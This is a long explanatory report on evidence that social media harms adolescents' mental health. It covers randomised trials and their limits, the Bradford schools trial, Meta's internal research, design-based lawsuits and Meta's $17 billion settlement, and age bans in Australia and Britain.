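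The observed rise was larger. The share of American teenagers with a major depressive episode doubled between 2010 and 2019. In the example, doubling the share from 10% to 20% would take a shift of 0.44 SD. A shift of 0.085 SD would account for about a sixth of the extra cases, and a shift of 0.2 SD for about two-fifths. On these figures, social media could be an important cause of the rise without being the main one.

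The calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that everyone's score shifts equally. The second assumption is probably false. The average would also worsen by 0.085 SD if a random tenth of adolescents each got worse by 0.85 SD and nobody else changed. About 12.3% would then score above the cut-off, compared with 11.6% if everyone's score shifted equally. If the harm fell only on adolescents who were already above the cut-off, the share would stay at 10% even though those adolescents had become more ill.

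The effects would also have to hold for adolescents over many years, as with Haidt and Rausch's calculation. Braghieri and colleagues made a similar calculation for college students. They estimated that Facebook's arrival raised the share with severe depression by about 3 percentage points, roughly 24% of the increase between 2000 and 2019. To do this, they assumed that students' use of Facebook and its effects stayed the same after 2005 and that harm did not build up over time. But they also found that the harm grew with exposure, which casts doubt on the last assumption.

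Young adults' scores on a questionnaire about psychological distress worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022. In the Instagram trial, leaving the app for five weeks gave people aged 18 to 24 a benefit about 17% as large. Allcott and colleagues warn that this does not mean Instagram caused 17% of the worsening, because a whole population adopting an app over 15 years may have quite different effects from individuals leaving it for five weeks.

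### What these trials leave out

The most obvious gap in the experiments is the lack of children. Monika Neff Lind, Stephen Schueller and Candice Odgers reviewed 40 randomised experiments on cutting down on social media and found no participants under 16, according to ScienceBlog's *Governments Are Banning Teens from Social Media Without Any Evidence*. The average age in the trials that Burnell's team pooled was 23. Adolescents might be more vulnerable than adults, as Haidt and Rausch believe, or might lose more when they can't reach their friends. Lind and her colleagues note that the benefits of cutting down tend to increase with age in existing meta-analyses, but comparing adults of different ages provides little evidence about 13-year-olds.

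Eight of the 40 experiments found no effect, and in eight others people felt worse, for example because they became lonelier. The June 2026 analysis reported "no evidence of harm" from cutting down, but that describes the average effect, and a treatment that helps on average can still leave some people worse off.

The trials were also short. People cut down on social media for about 16 days on average, and half the trials lasted a week or less. A break that short may not undo years of harm, but part of the benefit may also come from novelty and could fade by the third month.

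Participants always know whether they have given up social media. Many have heard for years that it is bad for them, so they may expect to feel better and report that they do. The 2020 election trial reduced this problem by asking everyone to deactivate for at least a week, so that both groups felt they were taking part in a study of quitting. It also found some of the smallest effects. This may be because expectations inflated the results of other trials, or because the comparison group's week off did them some lasting good.

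Facebook's launch affected whole colleges, so it allows a rough check on Felton's objection that trials of people quitting alone could miss most of the harm. Severe depression rose by 0.07 SD when Facebook arrived, and deactivating Facebook in the 2018 trial reduced feelings of depression by 0.09 SD. Braghieri and colleagues say the similarity is consistent with most of the harm coming from people's own use. That counts somewhat against Felton's objection, but the two studies looked at very different versions of Facebook, more than a decade apart.

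### Trials with teenagers

The IRL ("in real life") Trial in Bradford, in northern England, should fill several of these gaps. It aims to recruit about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15. Amy Orben, who led the study of sensitive ages described earlier, runs it with Dan Lewer of the Bradford Institute for Health Research. According to the University of Cambridge's *Thousands of UK schoolchildren to take part in major study*, Orben knows of no earlier high-quality study that removed or substantially reduced social media use among healthy people under 18.

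*The IRL Trial* (ISRCTN, 2026) describes a plan to randomise 30 to 36 whole year groups, with at least one restricted and one unrestricted year group in each school. Pupils in the restricted groups install an app that limits social media to an hour a day in total and blocks it from 9pm to 7am. The others install the same app, but it only records their use. The restrictions last six weeks and cover platforms including TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram and YouTube, but not WhatsApp, because many families rely on it.

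The main outcome is anxiety, which pupils report on a questionnaire before the restrictions begin and after six weeks. The researchers will also measure depression, well-being, sleep, bullying and time spent with friends and family, according to the Bradford Institute for Health Research's *Bradford will be the site of the world’s first major trial*. There are no results yet, as recruitment runs from September 2026 to March 2027 and the team hopes to finish its analysis by the middle of summer 2027.

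Because most of their classmates face the same limits, pupils in a restricted year group don't have to cut back alone. The trial still won't show the effects of years of use, and pupils will know which group they are in. It may also miss an effect as small as the 0.06 SD found for Facebook. A result near zero would be good evidence against a large short-term benefit from this kind of limit, but weaker evidence that social media is safe, since the pupils can still use it for an hour a day.

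The British government has also paid for a smaller study of families. *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026), by the research company Savanta, describes 309 interviews with 13- to 17-year-olds and their parents before a one-month trial in May 2026. One group limited each app to 15 minutes a day, another blocked social media from 9pm to 7am, a third deleted the apps, and a comparison group changed nothing.

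The night curfew was the easiest to enforce and brought the most consistent reports of better sleep, and many families kept it afterwards. Teenagers who deleted the apps described better concentration and more family time, but also the greatest loss of contact with friends. Families found the 15-minute limit hardest to keep, partly because it cut off conversations. Participants in all three groups described feeling frustrated at first and calmer after the first week. Ferguson's critics would expect this pattern if short trials mostly record withdrawal.

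These interviews can't establish that the restrictions caused the improvements. Savanta took families' preferences into account when forming the groups, and some families then switched to a different restriction. The month also included a school holiday with good weather. The teenagers' friends stayed online, which probably made the restrictions feel lonelier than a rule for everyone would. The study is more useful for choosing what to test, and it suggests that a curfew may be worth testing separately from a daily limit. The Bradford trial combines the two, so it won't show which one caused any effect it finds.

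### Why expert reviews disagree

In 2023 the US Surgeon General warned that heavy and problematic social media use posed a "profound risk" to young people, citing research in which heavy users later had twice the risk of depression. The National Academies of Sciences, which advises the US government, sounded more reassuring in a report that Zuckerberg cited to the US Senate in 2024. He said the report did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' mental health at the population level.

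Some of the disagreement arises because people are answering different questions. The sentence Zuckerberg cited is about historical trends. Haidt and Rausch point out that the same report has a long chapter on harms to individual young people, which is relevant to product safety.

Reviewers also rely on different studies. In another chapter of the volume edited by Helliwell and colleagues, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared three prominent reports on social media and adolescent mental health. The reports cited similar types of research but shared less than 1% of their sources. They also differed in how accurately they described the studies, how openly they acknowledged limitations and how firmly they stated their conclusions. Przybylski has taken a side in this debate, as co-author of the 2019 paper that compared technology use with eating potatoes, but anyone can check the overlap by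 comparing the reference lists.

Such a small overlap is possible because the literature is huge. Hancock's review alone covered 226 studies. The National Academies cited its finding of almost no link with overall well-being, but the review's separate figures for depression and anxiety would have given a committee that relied on them more reason to worry. Counting the expert bodies on each side is therefore a poor way to judge the evidence. Checking which question each body answered and whether it considered the experiments is more informative. Many of the experiments are too recent for the 2023 and 2024 reports to have included.

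## How opinion, courts and governments turned

While expert reviews disagreed about social media, public opinion of it grew more negative. In spring 2018, 24% of American teenagers told the Pew Research Center that social media had a mostly negative effect on people their age, and 31% said the effect was mostly positive. The negative share rose to 32% in 2022 and 48% in autumn 2024, while the positive share fell to 11%, according to *Teens, Social Media and Mental Health* (Faverio, Anderson and Park, 2025). Pew used a different survey panel in 2018, so the rise since 2022 is the more reliable part of the trend. Worsening mental health can't explain that rise, because depression among American teenagers was falling in those years.

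Far fewer teenagers thought social media was bad for them personally. In 2024, 14% said its effect on them was mostly negative, up from 9% in 2022, while 28% called it mostly positive and 58% neither. One reason for the gap may be that people generally think media influence others more than themselves, which communication researchers call the third-person effect. Teenagers may also be thinking of a few badly affected classmates. If four students in a class of 30 are miserable online, the other 26 can truthfully say that social media hasn't harmed them and still say that it is bad for people their age. The 14% figure may also be too low, because some teenagers don't notice the harm or don't like to admit it.

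News coverage may have widened the gap. Teenagers know their own experience at first hand, but much of what they believe about teenagers in general comes from adults and the media. The share who saw harm to their peers rose by 16 points in two years, while the share who saw harm to themselves rose by five. The wording of the question also makes a difference. About one in five teenagers said social media hurt their mental health, more than the 14% who said it harmed them overall, so some must have thought its benefits made up for that. The 14% is probably a better guide to how many teenagers social media harms than the 48% who saw harm to their peers, though Faverio and colleagues did not design the survey to establish cause.

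### Who persuaded the public

The public argument grew quickly in 2017, when The Atlantic published Jean Twenge's article *Have Smartphones Destroyed a Generation?* Twenge had noticed that loneliness and depression among American teenagers began to rise around 2012, just as the share of Americans who owned a smartphone passed half. Her evidence was new, but it consisted of matching dates and correlations between screen time and unhappiness. Orben and Przybylski later compared the size of this kind of correlation with that between eating potatoes and well-being.

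The US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, had better evidence for his advisory of May 2023, including the study of Facebook's launch at American colleges. But the advisory was new mainly because it put the burden of proof on the claim that social media is safe. Murthy wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to call it sufficiently safe for children.

Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* followed in March 2024 and became a bestseller. It mostly gathered existing studies, but it added a set of rules (no smartphones before high school, no social media before 16, phone-free schools and more unsupervised play) and a reason for families to adopt them together. A girl whose mother refuses her an account is left out of the group chat, but if the whole class waits, nobody is left out. Many parents had presumably felt this problem long before anyone described it.

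In 2023, before the book or any verdict, 81% of American adults wanted social media companies to require parental consent for minors' accounts, and 69% wanted limits on minors' time, according to Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16*. By 2026 these shares had risen to 85% and 78%. In the 2026 survey, 56% supported a ban for under-16s, 21% opposed it and 23% were unsure. Support for the ban was 65% among parents of children under 18 and 52% among adults under 30, many of whom had grown up with social media. It was nearly as high among Democrats (54%) as among Republicans (59%).

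In Pew's 2024 survey, 44% of parents who were at least somewhat worried about teenagers' mental health named social media as the worst influence on it, compared with 22% of similarly worried teenagers. Parents can form a view from nightly arguments about a phone without reading any research, but they can't tell from those arguments whether the phone is making their child depressed.

### What Facebook's own researchers found

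In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied before she left. One slide about Instagram read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." According to another, among teenagers who had had suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced the wish to kill themselves to Instagram.

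Facebook's head of research replied that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who already had problems with body image. The same survey asked about 11 other problems, including loneliness and anxiety, and girls who struggled with those were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. Some of the other research involved only 40 teenagers.

These objections are fair. The slides record what teenagers believed was causing their distress, so they are no stronger as evidence of harm than Pew's surveys. They are much stronger evidence of what Facebook's staff had told one another while the company was planning a version of Instagram for children under 13. Facebook paused that plan within two weeks. People who would not follow a dispute about standard deviations could understand that a company had been warned about its product and kept quiet.

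A second disclosure concerned a better study, Project Mercury, in which Facebook's researchers worked with the survey company Nielsen in 2020 to learn what happens when people deactivate their accounts. Reuters reported the results in November 2025, citing a court filing by school districts suing the company. People who stopped using Facebook for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others less. According to the filing, Meta ended the project and told staff that negative media coverage had tainted the findings. One researcher protested that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another worried that staying silent would resemble what tobacco companies had done.

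Meta answers that it stopped the study because the method was flawed, and that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them naturally felt better when they left. Expectations are a real weakness in such experiments, but the published trials share it, and they have mostly found small benefits too. The filing also came from Meta's opponents, who chose what to quote. Researchers in 2025 were already familiar with small benefits from leaving Facebook, but it was new to them that Meta had seen one five years earlier and not published it.

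### Suing over design

American law had long protected social media companies from most lawsuits over harm to users. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields them from responsibility for what other people post. If a boy sends a girl a cruel message on Instagram, she may be able to sue the boy but usually not Meta.

Lawyers for young users therefore attacked features the companies had built themselves, such as autoplay and endless scrolling. They argued that a service that starts the next video automatically keeps children watching longer than they intend, whatever the videos contain. *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* (Futrelle, 2026) traces the approach to the tobacco cases, in which lawyers showed that companies knew their products were harmful, made them addictive anyway and hid what they knew.

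Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that these lawyers have relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects, which makes Section 230 largely ineffective without repealing it. The objection is stronger for recommendations than for notifications. A notification at two in the morning can wake a child whatever it is about, but a recommendation system that shows a girl dieting videos harms her through the videos, which other users made.

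The first of these cases to reach a verdict was brought by Kaley, a 20-year-old woman who had begun using Instagram at nine. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health problems, including anxiety, suicidal thoughts and a distorted view of her body. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. In March 2026, after five weeks, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The $6 million total is less than Meta alone earns in an hour, by Futrelle's figures, but thousands of similar lawsuits were pending.

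The judge refused the companies a new trial in June, and both appealed in July. They had argued throughout that the case encroached on Section 230, so the appeal could determine whether the design argument holds in California. YouTube had also argued that it isn't a social media platform.

A New Mexico jury awarded the state $375 million after finding that Meta had hidden the full extent of the harm its apps did to mental health, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. In August 2026 a judge ruled that Meta had helped fuel the state's youth mental health crisis. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that the $567 million is for treatment and prevention. The judge also ordered changes to Meta's apps, and Meta said it would appeal, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction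 trial* (2026).

### What a verdict proves about harm

Kaley's jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence probably harmed one woman. Under California's standard jury instructions, negligence counts as a cause if it was a substantial factor in the harm, which means more than a remote or trivial one, even if it was not the only cause. A jury can therefore find for the plaintiff while accepting that she had other troubles, and without deciding whether social media harms teenagers in general.

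Population studies can't settle such a case either. Suppose heavy use really does double the risk of depression, from 10% to 20%. Of every 20 depressed heavy users, 10 would have been depressed anyway, so without further information the chance that heavy use caused any one user's depression is exactly half. If heavy use multiplies the risk by R, the chance is

(R − 1) / R

which passes the civil standard of "more likely than not" only when R is greater than 2. The ratio of 2.65 that Haidt and Rausch report for British girls would give 62%, if heavy use explained the whole difference. Facebook's arrival at American colleges, which by its researchers' conversion raised the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, would give only 7%.

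The formula leaves out people whose existing depression got worse, which was closer to Kaley's claim. A jury can also hear evidence that no survey collects, such as when the plaintiff's symptoms began and what else was happening in her life. This evidence can justify a verdict for her even if most users come to no harm, but because it is specific to her, the verdict is weak evidence about other users. The New Mexico ruling is closer to the question about historical trends because it concerns young people across a whole state. But the judge was weighing evidence that the two sides had brought, so the ruling adds no new data for anyone who doubts that evidence.

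Lawsuits have helped research more by forcing companies to hand over documents. These documents revealed Project Mercury and the Snapchat employee's figure for sextortion reports.

Judges chose some cases as "bellwethers", representative tests that help both sides estimate what thousands of others are worth. Most of these have settled, which leaves fewer further trials to show how often juries side with the plaintiffs. In July 2026 a plaintiff settled with TikTok, YouTube and Snap and dropped her case against Meta, and in the autumn all four companies settled with two more teenagers just before opening statements. The first federal case by a school district also settled, in May, and the next is due in January 2027, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against the companies.

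Bansal (2026), in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, asked law professors why the companies were settling. Gregory Dickinson of the University of Nebraska said the companies have decent defences, because it is hard for a plaintiff to show that a specific feature harmed her. But he said they are unsympathetic defendants and would rather pay than risk a massive verdict, even in cases they might win. If he is right, the settlements are better evidence of how the companies expect juries to react than of what their products do to teenagers.

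### Meta's deal with the states

The largest settlement came on 26 August 2026, eight days into a federal trial in which states accused Meta of designing its apps to hook children and of misleading the public about the risks. Meta agreed to pay 52 attorneys general up to $18 billion over ten years and to restrict how teenagers use Instagram and Facebook. It denied wrongdoing. The judge approved the main agreement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

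The reported totals differ because Texas made its own deal for more than $1 billion, separate from the main agreement, which is worth up to $17.1 billion, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains. About $459 million of the money settles older privacy complaints unrelated to mental health. Meta counts $12.7 billion as guaranteed. It owes the other $5.3 billion only if its rivals accept similar limits and the most profitable of them make comparable payments.

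PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) describes how the limits on under-18s would tighten if Meta's rivals Snap, TikTok and YouTube all joined.

| | Meta alone | If Snap, TikTok and YouTube join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours across both apps | 1 hour per app, 2 hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |
| How long the limits last | 5 years | 10 years |

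Only a parent can relax these limits. Messages don't count towards the two hours, and neither do videos of 22 minutes or longer. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers, mute most notifications at night and during school hours, and let teenagers choose a feed that shows only posts from accounts they follow, newest first. The settlement also bans filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

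Several of these terms address plausible routes to harm. The night block could protect sleep, and hiding likes removes one way for teenagers to compare themselves with friends. But the block starts too late to stop a 13-year-old who has to get up at seven from watching Reels until midnight. There is also little evidence for the daily limit, and even the Bradford trial will test a stricter one.

A teenager who runs out of time on Instagram can also open TikTok. Meta itself makes this point, and the 2020 election trial supports it, since adults who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. Meta has publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to join the agreement, even though it could have to pay another $5.3 billion if they do. Presumably it would rather pay than be the only company that cuts teenagers off after two hours.

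Other critics say the deal leaves the product largely as it was. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, says in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) that it doesn't address endless scrolling. Meta can also keep personalised recommendations and targeted advertising, as The Jerusalem Post's *Meta settles for $18 billion in claims* notes. Meetali Jain, who runs the litigation group Tech Justice Law, objected to how heavily the deal relies on parents. Teenagers get less protection if their parents don't understand the settings or approve requests to end an argument.

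An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies, but the states must apparently keep the auditor's reports confidential, so parents may never see them. Researchers may gain more, because Meta must share data from consenting users with a new foundation. This could give researchers the records they have lacked for years of what teenagers saw, although teenagers who agree to share their data may differ from those who refuse.

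Meta doesn't seem to have made the deal because of new scientific evidence. Before the trial, it said that four of the states wanted up to $1.4 trillion in penalties. When the deal was made, Instagram's head had just testified and Zuckerberg was due to follow. The Jerusalem Post puts the deal's total at three to four months of Meta's profit. The company had long argued that it couldn't have misled anyone about "social media addiction" because psychiatrists don't recognise such a condition. That is a reasonable objection to the term, but a child who can't stop scrolling at midnight still has a problem, even if it has no official name.

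### Australia raises the age

Australia's parliament passed its age limit in November 2024, when no randomised trial had tested cutting down on social media in anyone under 16. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, has said he began work on a state ban after his wife read Haidt's book and told him to do something. The federal government then took up the idea, although more than 140 experts signed an open letter that called a ban too blunt an instrument.

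Since 10 December 2025, the platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Companies that fail risk fines of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face no penalty. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, is working with Stanford University researchers to follow more than 4,000 children and a parent of each for over two years. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* compares their answers from shortly before the law took effect with those from three months after.

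| | Before | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 10 to 15 with an account on a restricted platform | 52% | 42% |
| Children who used a restricted platform | 86% | 81% |
| Children who used social media at least daily | 61% | 58% |
| Parents unaware of their child's use, among children who used it | about 1 in 4 | about 1 in 3 |

Most children who had accounts kept them, and few used elaborate tricks to do so. About half of those who kept an account said the platform had not yet checked their age, and others had accounts that listed them as 16 or older. Many could also watch without logging in or on somebody else's account, which helps explain why use fell less than account ownership.

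Parents may know less because children have started hiding their use, or because parents assume the law has ended it. Either would be harmful. A 12-year-old who receives a threat on an account she isn't supposed to have may be less willing to show the threat to her mother.

Children used messaging services more and played online games more often, but reported little change in sport, in time with friends and family, or in going without sleep to stay online. Nearly two-thirds said the law had not affected them. So few children have left social media that these results are only weak evidence against the idea that keeping them off it would help them. The results are stronger evidence that the platforms have enforced the law poorly.

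Even the small changes are hard to interpret. The first survey took place in November and December, near the end of the Australian school year, and the second in March and April, so some of the difference may be seasonal. The surveys had no comparison group of similar children without a ban. Children may also have become less willing to admit in a survey that they have an account.

Attitudes shifted as the law's supporters had hoped. Fewer children thought that most people their age used social media or that those without it were missing out, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. If a product trap keeps children on social media, these beliefs are part of it and would have to weaken before many children left willingly. The changes were modest, though. Children still thought the right age for an account was 13.6 on average, compared with 15.2 for parents. About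 two in three parents supported the law both before it took effect and three months later.

### Britain's rules and the case against bans

In December 2026 the British government laid regulations before Parliament that will bar under-16s from holding social media accounts from 26 May 2027. The rules will cover services that let people view other users' content and that either have an endless feed or combine features such as visible likes and recommendations with a prominent way to interact. The government expects these to include YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, Reddit and Discord, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026). Children will still be able to use messaging apps, music services such as Spotify and educational apps such as Duolingo.

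Because the rules depend on a service's features, a company could presumably keep its younger users by offering a service without the restricted ones. This partly answers the complaint that bans relieve companies of the need to make their products safer. The government also plans to stop companies from offering endless feeds to people without accounts, a loophole that many Australian children seem to have used. It plans an overnight curfew and no autoplay by default for 16- and 17-year-olds, who will be able to change both settings.

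Opponents argue that a ban takes away the benefits along with the harms. A gay boy in a small town will still have WhatsApp, but it can't help him much if he doesn't yet know anyone to message. The loss may be greatest for children with the least support at home, whose parents are unlikely to find them an alternative. In 2026 the United Nations human rights office warned that simply blocking children from social media is not an effective long-term solution, according to *Meta, TikTok and YouTube to pay millions*.

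Age assurance, which means establishing or estimating a user's age, creates another difficulty. A platform can't identify under-16s without checking older users too, so adults may have to show a document or let software estimate their age from their face. Lax checks leave children on the platform, as in Australia, while strict ones lock out some 17-year-olds who look young. Under Meta's American settlement, if the company uses commercial age checks, they may mistake no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds for adults after a year.

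Critics object that trials have found only small benefits from quitting social media. Supporters of a ban can reply with Felton's point that people in those trials mostly quit alone, whereas a ban is meant to apply to their friends too. But that reply assumes children benefit more when their friends also quit, which nobody has measured.

Britain's rules will take effect a few weeks before the Bradford researchers expect to finish their analysis. A large improvement in anxiety would greatly strengthen the case for the ban. If the trial finds almost no improvement, ministers could still defend the age limit as protection against sextortion and contact with predators, which seriously harm some children even if the average teenager's mood stays the same.

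## Why the benefits were seen before the harms

Instagram will be almost 17 years old when the Bradford researchers finish their analysis in summer 2027, but its users could tell what it was good for on the day they joined. At least six factors contributed to this delay. Each applies only under certain conditions, so some might not apply to another product. The factors explain why harm, if there is any, is discovered late, but they are not evidence that a product does harm.

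### Fast benefits and slow harms

A boy who has just moved house joins Instagram, hears from an old friend within the hour and knows why he feels better. If his sister becomes depressed two years after joining, she may blame school, a break-up or herself, and she may be partly right. She could only tell how Instagram affected her by comparing her life with one in which she never joined.

Teenagers' answers to a Pew survey fit this explanation. Teenage TikTok users were about four times as likely to say the app hurt their sleep, which they could notice the next morning, as to say it hurt their mental health. But TikTok may simply do more damage to sleep than to mental health.

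People don't fully learn even when they can compare life with and without a platform. In the 2018 trial that paid adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, the median user wanted about $100 to leave. Those who left became slightly happier, yet they still wanted about $86 to stay off for another four weeks. Sunstein discusses this puzzle in his chapter of the volume edited by Helliwell and colleagues. People may have stuck close to their first answer, or the improvement may have been too small to remember. They may also have wanted things that don't improve anyone's mood, such as political news, in which case they weren't making a mistake.

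People see a harm before the benefits when the harm is quick and has one obvious cause. For example, a boy being blackmailed over a naked picture knows within minutes what has gone wrong.

### The first users were older and keener

Facebook admitted only college students for its first year and a half. Children came later, as they got their own phones. Researchers cannot study how a phone affects nine-year-olds until enough of them have one. The UK government's *Feasibility Study of Methods and Data to Understand the Impact of Smartphones* (2025) reports that 24% of British children aged 8 to 11 owned a smartphone in 2015 and 61% in 2024. Among those aged 12 to 15, the share rose from 69% to 96%.

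Early users also probably like a service for its own sake, since they join when few other people are on it. Many later users join because everyone else has. The first surveys of a new service would therefore make it look better than later surveys would, even if the later users were no younger.

Age can help explain why the harms were seen later only if children start using a technology later than adults and are also easier to harm. Orben's study of British 10- to 21-year-olds gives some support to the idea that girls of 11 to 13 are especially sensitive to social media, but it also found heightened sensitivity at 19. And Facebook's launch harmed college students, who were its first users, so their age can't explain why nobody noticed the harm.

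### The product changes before the results are in

Research may take four years or more from seeking funding to publication, according to the UK government's study, whereas TikTok passed 15 million British users in two years. Getting funding can take more than a year, and researchers then need ethical approval, several rounds of data and a journal willing to publish.

The same study compares social media with cars. A crash test on one model stays valid for every car of that model, so knowledge accumulates. But two girls using Instagram at the same moment see different things, and what they both see will change after the next redesign. Ellison's team, for example, sent out its Facebook survey five months before the News Feed appeared.

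Because online services change, old findings of both benefit and harm are unreliable. The internet of the 1990s seems to have got better for its users while Kraut's team was studying it. A service is more likely to get worse for its users when the company earns more the longer they stay, as social media companies do.

Findings stay useful longer if researchers study something that redesigns don't change. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) advises them to pick one distinctive use of a technology, one group of people and one period of time, rather than ask what "social media" does to "children". For example, a study of how phone notifications affect people at night should still be useful after the app has changed its feed.

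### Small averages need large samples

Suppose a new feed worsens the mood of one user in 20 by a full standard deviation (SD) and leaves the other 19 as they were. The average falls by only 0.05 SD. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups, by the usual test of statistical significance, researchers need roughly

people per group = 15.7 / d²

where d is the true difference in SD.

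| True difference | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | about 390 |
| 0.1 SD | about 1,570 |
| 0.05 SD | about 6,280 |

If the researchers knew in advance which users were vulnerable and studied only them, the difference would be one standard deviation, and about 17 people per group would be enough to detect it.

Early studies were far too small to reliably detect an effect the size of the one economists later found for Facebook's arrival at colleges, which was 0.085 standard deviations. Ellison's survey had 286 replies. Even if it had measured depression, a comparison of the heavier-using half with the lighter-using half would have had about a one-in-nine chance of detecting a difference that small.

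A correlation can hide a troubled minority even in a huge sample. Twenge and two co-authors analysed social media use and life satisfaction for the volume edited by Helliwell and colleagues. Among boys in Central and Eastern Europe, the correlation between the two was only −0.01, but the heaviest users were 59% more likely than light users to rate their lives at 4 or below. Heavy users were also more likely to choose a perfect 10, so the extremes largely cancelled out in the correlation. *Two common practices that minimize evidence of risks*, a recent preprint, attributes some of the disagreement between researchers who analyse the same data to this reliance on correlations.

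An average can hide a minority who benefit just as easily. It is a good enough guide when a product affects everyone about equally.

### Companies hold the records

Researchers usually have to ask young people what they saw on social media. The UK government's study cites a review of 126 studies of social media and risky behaviour such as smoking and drinking, in which only five of 235 measures of social media use came from usage data. The companies have those data and constantly run experiments on their users to see which design earns more. They could measure sleep or mood in the same experiments. Facebook did something like this in Project Mercury but did not release the results.

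Records of what platforms showed a user can matter a great deal. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died by suicide in 2017. The inquest examined material that platforms had shown her and concluded in 2022 that she had died from depression and "the negative effects of online content". Orben and Matias (2025) recount in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* that the psychiatrist who reviewed this material slept badly for weeks afterwards. Few researchers see such records, and an inquest covers only one child.

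But company secrecy explains less of the delay than critics sometimes suggest. The study of Facebook's launch, published in 2022, needed nothing from Facebook. It used archived web pages and a student health survey whose last responses dated from 2008, so researchers could have done most of the work more than ten years earlier.

### Nobody wants to leave alone

When people dislike a product, they usually stop using it, and others can see from the falling sales that something is wrong. But someone who stays on Instagram only because her friends are there looks the same in the company's figures as a satisfied customer.

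*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on this problem with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers first asked users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. To encourage honest answers, they said they would later draw a price at random and offer it only to students who had asked for that much or less. A student who would deactivate for $40 gains nothing by saying $60, and if the price drawn is $50, she misses an offer she would have accepted.

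Next, the researchers asked the same question but told students that everyone taking part at their university would get a similar request, so some of their friends would probably leave too. Finally, they asked how much students would pay, or want to be paid, to have all participants at their university, including themselves, deactivate together.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users want, to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
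| Users want, to quit when others get the same request | $39 | $37 |
| Users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Users and non-users together would pay for everyone to quit | $43 | $9 |
| Users who would be better off if everyone quit, by their own valuation | 60% | 46% |

The dollar figures are averages. A student who wants $55 to leave TikTok and would pay $24 to see it gone isn't contradicting herself, because the two questions compare TikTok with different alternatives. Let a campus without TikTok be worth $0 to her. Using TikTok along with everyone else is then worth −$24. Leaving alone would cost her another $55, so being the one person without it is worth −$79. The price she asks for quitting alone is the difference between the last two:

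−$24 − (−$79) = $55

She uses TikTok because it is the better of two bad options. For Instagram the corresponding values are −$6 and −$53.

When the researchers ran the experiment with map apps, which nobody uses to keep up with friends, only 5% of the students said they would prefer a world without them. This shows that the students weren't just hostile to phones or confused by the questions. Among users who wanted a platform gone, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

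The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, whose average user would pay only $6 for a shutdown and more than half of whose users would not gain from one. But the TikTok evidence is inconsistent. Although 60% of its users put a negative value on its existence, only 33% said, when asked directly, that they would prefer a world without it.

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives more reasons for caution. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users gave the account name required to take part. Some of those who refused didn't want to be offline while their friends were online, so the sample may have missed both devoted users and trapped ones. The Instagram results include only 25 non-users. The researchers also said they would carry out the joint shutdown only if two-thirds of a university's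 students signed up, and participants in the Instagram study put the chance of that at about 45%.

All the students were adults, and they put a price on TikTok's existence but did not report how it affected their health. A student may want it gone for another reason, such as the evenings she wastes on it. Still, the experiment supports Felton's point that quitting alone differs from quitting together, at least in how much people value each.

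This kind of trap exists only when other people's use makes life worse for those who stay out. It weakens when a group can leave or stay out together, as when the parents of a whole class agree to delay their children's use.

### How a popular product can look valuable

Economists often value a free service by asking how much money people would want to give it up. In the Facebook trial, the median was $86 a month, which comes to $21.5 billion a month across roughly 250 million American users. Sunstein doubts that this sum measures how much better off Facebook makes people.

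He compares the problem to a Saturday night party. You would rather it were cancelled, but if it goes ahead you will go, because your friends might take your absence as a snub or grow closer without you. If asked how much money you would want to stay home, you might name a large sum. A researcher who added up such answers would conclude that the party greatly benefited its guests, including those who wanted it cancelled.

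The other common question, how much people would pay to use the service, produces a much lower figure. In Sunstein's national survey, the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use Facebook but would want $99 to stop. That 20-fold gap is unusually large, since people typically ask about twice as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. Sunstein suspects that some users regard their time on Facebook as wasted, and that others name a tiny sum in protest at paying for something that has always been free.

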